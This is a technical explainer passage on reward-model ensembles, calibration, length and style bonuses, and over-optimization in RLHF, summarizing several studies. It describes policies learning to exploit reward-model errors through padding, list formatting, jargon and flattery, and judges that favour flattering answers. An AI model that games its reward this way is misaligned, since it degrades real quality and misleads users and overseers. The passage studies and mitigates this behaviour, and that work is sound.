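The formula approaches the mean score when $\tau$ is very large and the minimum when $\tau$ is near zero. In the example, A scores 0.22 higher than B at $\tau=1$, but B scores 0.19 higher than A at $\tau=0.1$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. Choosing a rule therefore means making an assumption about how wrong the reward models could be.

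The normal approximation can be far too pessimistic with few models. At $\tau=0.1$, it gives A a score of about −0.7, although the lowest of the three scores is only −0.3. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% with five models. They still recommend the approximation as a default because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

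Developers can also keep the mean and reduce the influence of disputed pairs. They might multiply a pair's loss by one third when the vote is two to one, or use the average preference probability, here 58%, as a soft label. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces rewards in proportion to disagreement, but tests this only in grid worlds and on simulated robots. Hahami and colleagues mention another option, which is to send uncertain cases to a stronger language model.

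### Why the minimum needs a baseline

Averaging the raw scores is safe, because each model's offset for a prompt cancels when we compare A with B. The minimum doesn't have this property. Suppose the three models score the responses as follows, with the same margins as before:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 6.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 6.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

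Model 3 alone determines the result because its offset happens to be low. Adding 10 to both of its scores would leave the difference between them unchanged, but both minimums would then come from Model 1, and A would win by 0.8. The median and the variance penalty have the same problem, since different offsets look like disagreement.

Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the reward-model loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. This gives all the models roughly the same baseline, the midpoint between the two scores. Another approach is to calculate each model's average score for a few responses generated by the reference model, then subtract that average from the model's scores.

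The choice of baseline still matters. With B at zero, B wins by 0.3 under the minimum. With A at zero, B's scores are −0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, so A wins by 0.8. With the midpoint at zero, A wins by 0.25. Under the minimum, another response can beat the baseline only if every model scores it higher. The reference model's usual behaviour is therefore a sensible baseline, because moving away from it then requires strong evidence.

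### What ensembles repaired

Coste and colleagues treated the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of responses. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They then trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt. According to the true judge, the final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model when some labels were flipped, and about 30% higher when none were. With flipped labels, using the mean eventually led to *over-optimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

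With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced quality significantly. Training on the mean reward also seemed to push the policy toward responses on which the reward models disagreed. The variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold, whereas it grew 20% under the variance penalty. Adding a fourth model helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

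Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models with single models, using the mean and a larger T5 reward model as the judge. These are win rates against the starting policy:

| Scorer | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
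| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining made the reward models more diverse than varying the fine-tuning did, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Averaging the reward models' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, while taking the minimum was often worse. In reinforcement learning, ensembles made over-optimization rarer but did not eliminate it. A prompted PaLM 2 judge, which had not learned from the same preference data, detected more over-optimization than the T5 judge did.

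One likely reason for the contrast with Coste and colleagues is that the errors are of different kinds. Randomly flipped labels follow no pattern, so each model fits them somewhat differently and the errors partly average out. Real preference data can contain consistent biases that every model learns.

A more recent comparison, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), also found little difference between the rules. It used five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, and 7.5% for the best single scorer. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. The test was hard because a very small language model wrote the answers, and only about 41% of the problems had a correct one. Still,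 the mean looks like a reasonable default, because it needs neither a baseline nor a penalty setting. The case for a pessimistic rule is stronger when labels are very noisy and training is long.

### Averaging the weights

Scoring each response with an ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation as scoring it with one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared network. Its experiment again used a larger reward model as the true judge, and training with the shared network reduced over-optimization compared with standard PPO.

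Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead merge the reward models into one. They fine-tune several copies of the same pretrained language model with different data orders, learning rates and dropout settings. Some copies also start from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning on demonstrations. They then average the parameters:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

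Averaging the parameters gives a single network, so scoring takes no more compute than with one reward model. The averaging works because the copies share their pretraining and their parameters stay close enough together. With most neural networks, it would produce nonsense. Ramé and colleagues checked that a blend of two reward models was at least as accurate as the corresponding average of their separate accuracies.

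According to Ramé and colleagues, averaging the weights of reward models also weakens the errors they memorized from mislabelled pairs, whereas averaging their scores preserves those errors. Each training run memorizes mislabelled pairs in its own way, but the features that predict preferences in general tend to appear in every run, so averaging the weights keeps them. On summarization, a policy trained with the merged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, by their automatic preference measure. Merging more models, up to ten, delayed the collapse in quality.

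However, the models must share their pretraining, so the method can't use differences in pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most useful source of variety. A merged model also returns only one score, so developers can't use disagreement to penalize or drop a pair.

### Training against a family of reward models

The minimum treats each response separately. Fisch and colleagues apply pessimism to the policy as a whole. They define a family $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the best result under the least favourable member:

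$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i(x,y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Subtracting the reference model's average score under each reward model puts all the reward models on the same baseline. A family that is too small may not contain a good reward model, but if the family is too large, every change will lower the score from some member, and the policy will stay where it started.

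For a single reward model $r_i$ with optimal policy $\pi_i$, the highest value of the objective is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$. This follows from writing the reward as $\beta\log Z+\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and substituting it into the objective. The least favourable reward model is therefore the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference model. If the family contains all weighted averages of its members, that optimal policy solves the whole problem.

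In practice, Fisch and colleagues use the squared regression loss on reward margins and add a second KL term with strength $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\min_{r_i\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}}(r_i,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This KL term reverses the usual order of the two policies. It averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalizes a policy that makes any of them very unlikely. This helps prevent the failure in which DPO makes even the chosen response unlikely.

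The first term lets the policy match whichever reward model it already fits best. Suppose a batch contains only the pair A–B. The implicit margin starts at zero, and the nearest of the three targets is −0.3, so this term initially pushes the policy towards B even though two of the three models prefer A. Fisch and colleagues choose the best-fitting model for a whole batch, which makes such reversals less likely.

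The researchers tested the method on summaries with a deliberate length bias. They labelled all the pairs with a reward model acting as the true judge, then built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained the family's five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won half the time or less, the family generally outperformed the other methods and clearly beat DPO. This was the harder case because the true judge tended to score long summaries higher. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model worked best.

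The policy often matched reward models whose length bias was the opposite of that in its training data, which may explain the family's success. But the researchers had to know which bias to vary. An ensemble of different checkpoints from one training run brought no gain. On helpfulness data without an added bias, policies trained with the family won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 65.6% for those trained with a single distilled reward model and 64.2% for those trained with DPO.

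All of these experiments were offline, so the policy never generated new responses that might exploit the whole family. The benefits of caution during offline training may not carry over to online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively offline can exploit reward models more when they later train online.

### Errors that every model shares

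The rules above can only help with errors that differ between models. Suppose all three models in the running example overrate A by one point because of its confident tone. Without that error, the margins would be −0.2, −0.5 and −1.3, and every model would prefer B. The shared error doesn't change the spread between the models, so it can't be detected from the spread.

Afrin and Shihab give a general version of this argument. Split each model's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. With $J$ models,

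$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Adding models shrinks the individual part of the error but not the shared part, and disagreement depends only on the individual part. The scores alone can't reveal $c$, because in them a shared error looks the same as a real difference in quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an average close to the true reward is a safe training target, but the shared error limits how close averaging can bring the scores to the true reward.

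Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in their trained policies. The share of helpful answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easier to avoid. Policies trained on the ensemble changed in much the same ways as policies trained on its members.

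Using scorers from different developers doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgement of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy's accuracy on maths problems improved at first and then declined, while the average reward kept rising.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is $\rho$, the number of effective votes among $k$ judges is

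$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would provide only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. A test on pairs from RewardBench also gave about two effective votes.

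In Kohli's results, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their answer was wrong on 9% of these, compared with 28% across the whole set. An agreement filter that kept only unanimous verdicts would therefore remove most of the errors, along with about two thirds of the data. The remaining errors are the ones all nine judges share, and a policy would be trained on them as if they were the most reliable labels.

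Finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels or a program that checks answers. Disagreement may not even be a good guide to which pairs people should label. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

Another language model is a weak substitute for human labels, because its errors make the ensemble's scores look wrong in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside scorers can correct for this if the scorers' errors are independent. But in their comparison, scores from two scorers from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the measured quality of an ensemble depended on which scorer they used.

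## When score differences are miscalibrated

Several reward models can agree that A is better than B and all be wrong about how much better it is. Anyone with labelled comparisons can check the size of a margin, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a preference probability. A reward model is *calibrated* if these implied probabilities match how often the preferences hold:

$$P\big(y_1\succ y_2 \,\big|\, \sigma(\Delta)=p\big)=p \quad\text{for every } p$$

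For example, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in 69% of all pairs with a margin of 0.8.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration on comparisons that the reward model did not train on. They group the pairs by implied probability and count how often people chose the higher-scoring response in each group. For maths or code, a program that checks answers can replace the people. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

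| Implied probability | Pairs | Average implied probability | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 300 | 60% | 53% |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 61% |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 74% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of pairs. With $n_b$ of the $n$ pairs in group $b$, it is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed share}_b-\text{average implied probability}_b\big|$$

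In the table, this comes to 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.17. In every group, people agreed less often than the margins implied, so the reward model is overconfident, with margins about three times too wide.

A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful. Suppose a model gives every response the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred. If each comparison counts in both orders, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), the model's ECE is zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore relies mainly on measures such as the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and perfect predictions give 0.

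Errors can also cancel out within a group. Suppose the implied probability is 80%, but people agree with the reward model 90% of the time on cooking questions and 70% on code. With equal numbers of each, agreement averages 80% and the group looks calibrated. Developers have to measure each topic separately to find such errors.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 by converting the scores of the four responses to each prompt into probabilities of being the best. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The relationship was weakest for maths and precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake makes a whole answer wrong. Thies and colleagues did not train policies with these models, so the result doesn't show how much calibration matters for training.

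### Margins that are all too wide or too narrow

If a reward model's scores are all three times too large, the margin between A and B in the running example becomes 2.4 instead of 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the effects are:

| | Correct scores | Tripled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Implied preference for A over B | 69% | 92% |
| Target log-ratio gap for A–B | 8 | 24 |
| Starting weights for A–B and A–D, hard-label DPO | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
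| Starting weights, soft label or backward KL | 0.19 and 0.43 | 0.42 and 0.50 |
| Starting weights, squared regression | 0.8 and 2.6 | 2.4 and 7.8 |
| Pairs that pass a threshold of 1.5 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Hard-label DPO is unaffected because the order of the scores stays the same. Soft labels become almost hard, so the loss hardly distinguishes the close pair from the clear one. With squared regression, the effect is the same as cutting $\beta$ to a third. If $g$ is the log-ratio gap,

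$$(\beta g-3\Delta)^2=9\left(\frac{\beta}{3}\,g-\Delta\right)^2$$

The factor of 9 only makes the steps larger. A–B and A–C now also pass the threshold. If the original scores were right, people would disagree with 19% of the labels on pairs that pass, up from 13%.

Margins that are too narrow have the opposite effects. The policy stays closer to the reference model, and a threshold discards good pairs.

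Developers can cancel a uniform error by adjusting $\beta$ and the threshold, and may do so unknowingly when they tune these settings. Problems arise when they switch to another reward model but keep the old settings, and comparing the models' accuracy does not reveal the mismatch. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained 60 small reward models on the same pairs, using five loss functions with either hard or soft labels. Each soft-label version's accuracy was within one percentage point of its hard-label counterpart's, but its margins were only 78% to 93% as wide on average. When developers add up the scores of several reward models, each model's scale also acts as a hidden weight.

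Narrow margins can be correct. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found that reward models' margins on Anthropic's assistant data clustered near zero, while GPT-4's ratings of how strongly it preferred the chosen response were spread widely. They took the narrow margins as a sign that the models could not tell good responses from bad ones. But many of those margins may have been appropriate, because the models predicted the recorded choice only 59% to 72% of the time. Adding a required margin to the training loss raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%, but it also deliberately widens the margins, which could make a reward model overconfident.

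### A scale that varies between prompts

Suppose the scores are correct for cooking questions and three times too large for code. A value of $\beta$ that suits one topic is wrong for the other. A loss that matches margins moves the policy too far on code, and squared regression also gives code pairs three times the weight they should have. Selecting pairs by a margin threshold fills the training data with code. Hard-label DPO with best-against-worst pairs is again unaffected.

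*InfAlign* (2024) reports that the scale does vary in practice. For each of ten prompts, the researchers scored 100 responses from the reference model and compared each score with the response's rank. They call a score calibrated if it equals the share of reference responses that the response beats. On most prompts, the scores clearly deviated from this, by differing amounts. This standard differs from matching human preferences, and a reward model could fail it even if its score differences are right. If the responses to one prompt are nearly equal in quality, their scores should be close together whatever their ranks.

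### Bonuses for length and style

A bonus for some feature can change the sign of a margin, which rescaling never does. Suppose A is a padded answer that scores 2.0, of which 1.2 is a bonus for length, and B scores 1.2 with no bonus. Without its bonus A would score 0.8, so the real margin is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and people would prefer B 60% of the time.

Every loss now pushes the policy towards the worse response. Hard-label DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 and has no stopping point. The soft-label loss starts with a weight of 0.19 and stops at a log-ratio gap of 8 in favour of A, but the correct target is a gap of 4 in favour of B. The bonus also affects which pairs enter training, because long responses score highest more often and a threshold is more likely to keep a pair if the bonus has widened its margin.

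Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated such bonuses with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add, for example, more jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it again. Because both versions were rewritten, general effects of rewriting don't distort the comparison. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For each pair, they compared the majority vote of three people with the choices of four reward models and three prompted judges.

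The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. When one version had a list, they preferred it 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. The prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

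Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of the data used for the reward models, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The models had apparently learned to reward the features even where they did not improve the answer.

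### Rescaling with held-out comparisons

*Temperature scaling* corrects a uniform scale error by dividing every margin by a number $T$, chosen to fit human choices on held-out pairs:

$$\min_T\;-\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)}{T}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that people chose. If the scores were three times too large, the best temperature would be 3. Fitting this one number takes only a modest set of labelled comparisons, but they should resemble those in training. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the responses, so it has no effect on hard-label DPO and cannot remove a length bonus. It shrinks the bonus and the real difference in quality by the same factor.

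*Platt scaling* also fits an offset, replacing $\Delta/T$ with $a\Delta+b$. For a preference between two responses, $b$ should be zero, because swapping the responses must turn a probability of $p$ into $1-p$. The offset matters when the scorer estimates whether a single answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability. When Agnihotri and Kapoor put one public reward model's raw scores through the logistic function, the average predicted probability of correctness was 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

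If margins are accurate near zero and too wide further out, neither method fits well. *Isotonic regression*, described in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), can fit any curve in which a higher score never gets a lower probability. Its flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise when there are few labels.

Fitting a separate temperature for each topic can correct a scale that varies by topic. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose between listed options, fits one temperature for the whole model and another for each type of question with at least ten labelled examples. A temperature for each question type still fails when two data sources share a type and have opposite errors. Developers need more labels as the topics get narrower, and collecting enough comparisons for every prompt would be impractical.

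### Normalizing within each prompt

One can avoid using labels by dividing the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, as the original form of GRPO does. If the scores for one prompt are three times too large, so is their standard deviation, and the error cancels. But this also removes real differences in spread between prompts, and with two responses it leaves only the sign of the margin, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

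Normalizing each prompt's rewards inflates noise when the responses differ little in quality. Suppose scoring errors have a variance of 0.1. If the quality of the responses to a prompt has a variance of 1, noise makes up 9% of the variance in rewards. If quality has a variance of only 0.01, noise makes up 91%. After normalization, both prompts have the same influence on the policy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that the noise in a prompt's normalized update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

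*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) measured the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Leaving out the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative-writing score on a newer version of Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. It made little difference on maths, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. Normalization is therefore a poor fix for a noisy reward model, even if the scale of the scores varies between prompts.

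### Flattening the highest scores

The log-sigmoid transformation that Wang and colleagues use to combine aims also works with a single reward model:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with the score, but above it $u$ flattens out. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Few people would notice the difference, and the reward model may not detect it reliably. With $\beta=1$, training on raw scores still multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on $u$ multiplies it by only 1.01.

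In the running example, the transformation with a reference score of 1.0 shrinks the A–B margin from 0.8 to 0.28 and the A–D margin from 2.6 to 1.47. If all the scores, including the reference, were three times too large, the transformed A–B margin would grow only to 0.39. But the A–D margin would more than triple, to 4.76, because D is far below the reference. The transformation therefore reduces the effect of scale errors mainly among good responses. It keeps the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a reversed label and has no effect on hard-label DPO. The new margins no longer represent preference probabilities between responses.

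The method needs a reference score for each prompt but no new labels. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used the scores of refusals such as "I can't answer that". With PPO, policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates than those trained on raw rewards at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. The policies trained on transformed rewards also wrote fewer lists and less often told users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, because the offset cancels.

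*Poolwise* (2026) studied how to select the best responses from a pool covering many prompts, where offsets matter. The reference-based corrections it tested gave no clear improvement over raw scores on held-out data.

### Removing a length bonus

Dong and colleagues used a length penalty of 0.001 per character, which lowers the score by one point for every 1,000 characters. If another reward model's scores are three times as large, the same penalty is a third as strong. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used eight reward models to rank 184 language models and found that this penalty usually improved the ranking, but had no effect with one reward model and made the ranking worse with another.

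They propose estimating the bonus from the scores themselves. The method assumes that each score is the sum of the response's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

1. Score a large set of responses and record their lengths.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from the length, giving nearby lengths the most influence.
3. For each pair, subtract the difference between the two predicted scores from the reward margin.

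If responses as long as A average 1.6 points and those as long as B average 0.4, the correction subtracts 1.2 from A's margin over B. The margin falls from 0.8 to −0.4, which reverses the label. Unlike the earlier repairs, this one can therefore help hard-label DPO.

The correction needs no human labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. But it assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average. If longer answers are better for some prompts, the correction also removes part of the score difference that reflects their quality.

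Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Applying a length penalty before the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points. Applying the same approach to lists, headers and bold text gained about 1.8 points.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train policies. They took five responses per prompt from a Llama and a Gemma model, paired the best with the worst, and ran DPO. Correcting the scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. This measure adjusts for length, so it favours a method that removes a length bonus. However, the correction also made DPO lower the average result on eight other benchmarks by less.

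For features that are harder to count, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models instead, adding pairs in which the version with more padding, jargon or flattery was the rejected response. The models' disagreement with people on these features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. RewardBench results stayed about the same.

### A calibrated judge and a changing policy

A reward model that is calibrated before training may not stay calibrated, because the policy's responses change. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this in November 2026 with a model built by their company, FuturixAI. The model reads a maths problem and an answer and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They asked the question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and applied Platt scaling. They fitted the two scaling parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other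 language models, then kept the parameters fixed.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. For comparison, they used an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. It took its probabilities from the next-token predictions, while FuturixAI's model had a specially trained output layer. Other runs used random rewards or the answer key:

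| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's model | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

FuturixAI's model stayed better calibrated than the ordinary judge over the 25,600 answers in each run, and the policy trained with it did as well as the one trained with the answer key. But that policy's 1.3-point lead over the one trained with the ordinary judge could be due to chance, and each policy was trained only once.

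One reason for the small gain is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge's rewards could help much. An error shared by the whole group also cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The ordinary judge's rewards were too low by 0.09 to 0.13 on average, which raises its ECE but does no harm if every answer in a group loses the same amount. Ranking matters more. In groups with one correct answer, FuturixAI's model ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. Since FuturixAI's model was better at both ranking and calibration, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from calibration.

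Calibration was also poor on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, FuturixAI's model gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, a difference that could again be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers, but did not test this in training. On a fixed set of coding answers, recalibrating with 100 new labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

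These tests were possible because a program could check every answer. For open-ended requests, developers would need people to keep comparing the policy's latest responses. A reward model that judges correctness well may still give poor preference margins. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected responses, an ordinary scalar reward model had clearly better Brier scores than FuturixAI's model after both were calibrated with 100 labels.

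## When the policy learns to exploit the reward model

Developers test a reward model on existing responses, but during training the policy keeps generating new ones. Each update favours the responses that scored highest, whether they are good or merely overrated, so the policy learns the reward model's errors along with people's preferences. Responses usually still improve at first. Over-optimization sets in when the score keeps rising after quality has levelled off or begun to fall.

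### How a small error spreads

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses open with a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by one point. Only about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference model have the phrase in exactly one response, so the error would barely show up in a test on held-out comparisons. But the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{1/\beta}$. If responses with and without the phrase are otherwise alike, the share of responses with it grows from 1% to 3% with $\beta=1$, to 60% with $\beta=0.2$ and to 99.6% with $\beta=0.1$.

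The same formula shows when quality starts to fall. Write the score as $r=q+e$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. Then let $1/\beta$ grow, which loosens the policy's tie to the reference model. For each prompt, the averages over the optimal policy's responses change at these rates:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Cov}(q,e)$$

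The average score never falls, because a variance can't be negative. Quality rises while the policy's responses still differ a good deal in quality. Later, most responses may be decent and differ mainly in padding. If each extra paragraph adds half a point to a response's score but lowers its quality by 0.2 points, the covariance is negative and outweighs the variance. Further optimization then raises the score and lowers the quality.

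### Why fresh samples don't correct the scorer

Online sampling keeps the training responses close to the current policy, but a frozen reward model doesn't adapt to those responses. Fresh samples can even speed up exploitation. A fixed dataset contains a limited number of responses that the reward model overrates, whereas with online sampling, each update makes such responses more common. The next batch then contains new variants of them, and the variants that the reward model overrates most tend to get the highest scores.

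Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses before training doesn't fully solve the problem, even if the number of labels is unlimited. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward-model training minimizes the loss on those responses. No reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, so the best parameters depend on which responses the model has to score. After the first update, the policy produces a different mix of responses, for which other parameters would usually be better.

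### The first measured curves

Tracking over-optimization from start to finish with human labels would be very expensive, so Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by picking the best of $N$ responses, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

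The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ controls the early gain and $b$ the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-$N$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $a$ were three times $b$, for example, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at a KL divergence of about 55 and return to its starting level at about 400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it accurately predicted results with up to 60,000.

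Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell, and quality peaked higher. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

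Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where its score predicts quality less well. They argue that independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the improvement, not cause a fall.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another. The gold judge was also a model, so the experiments don't measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

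### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality can't exceed

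$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

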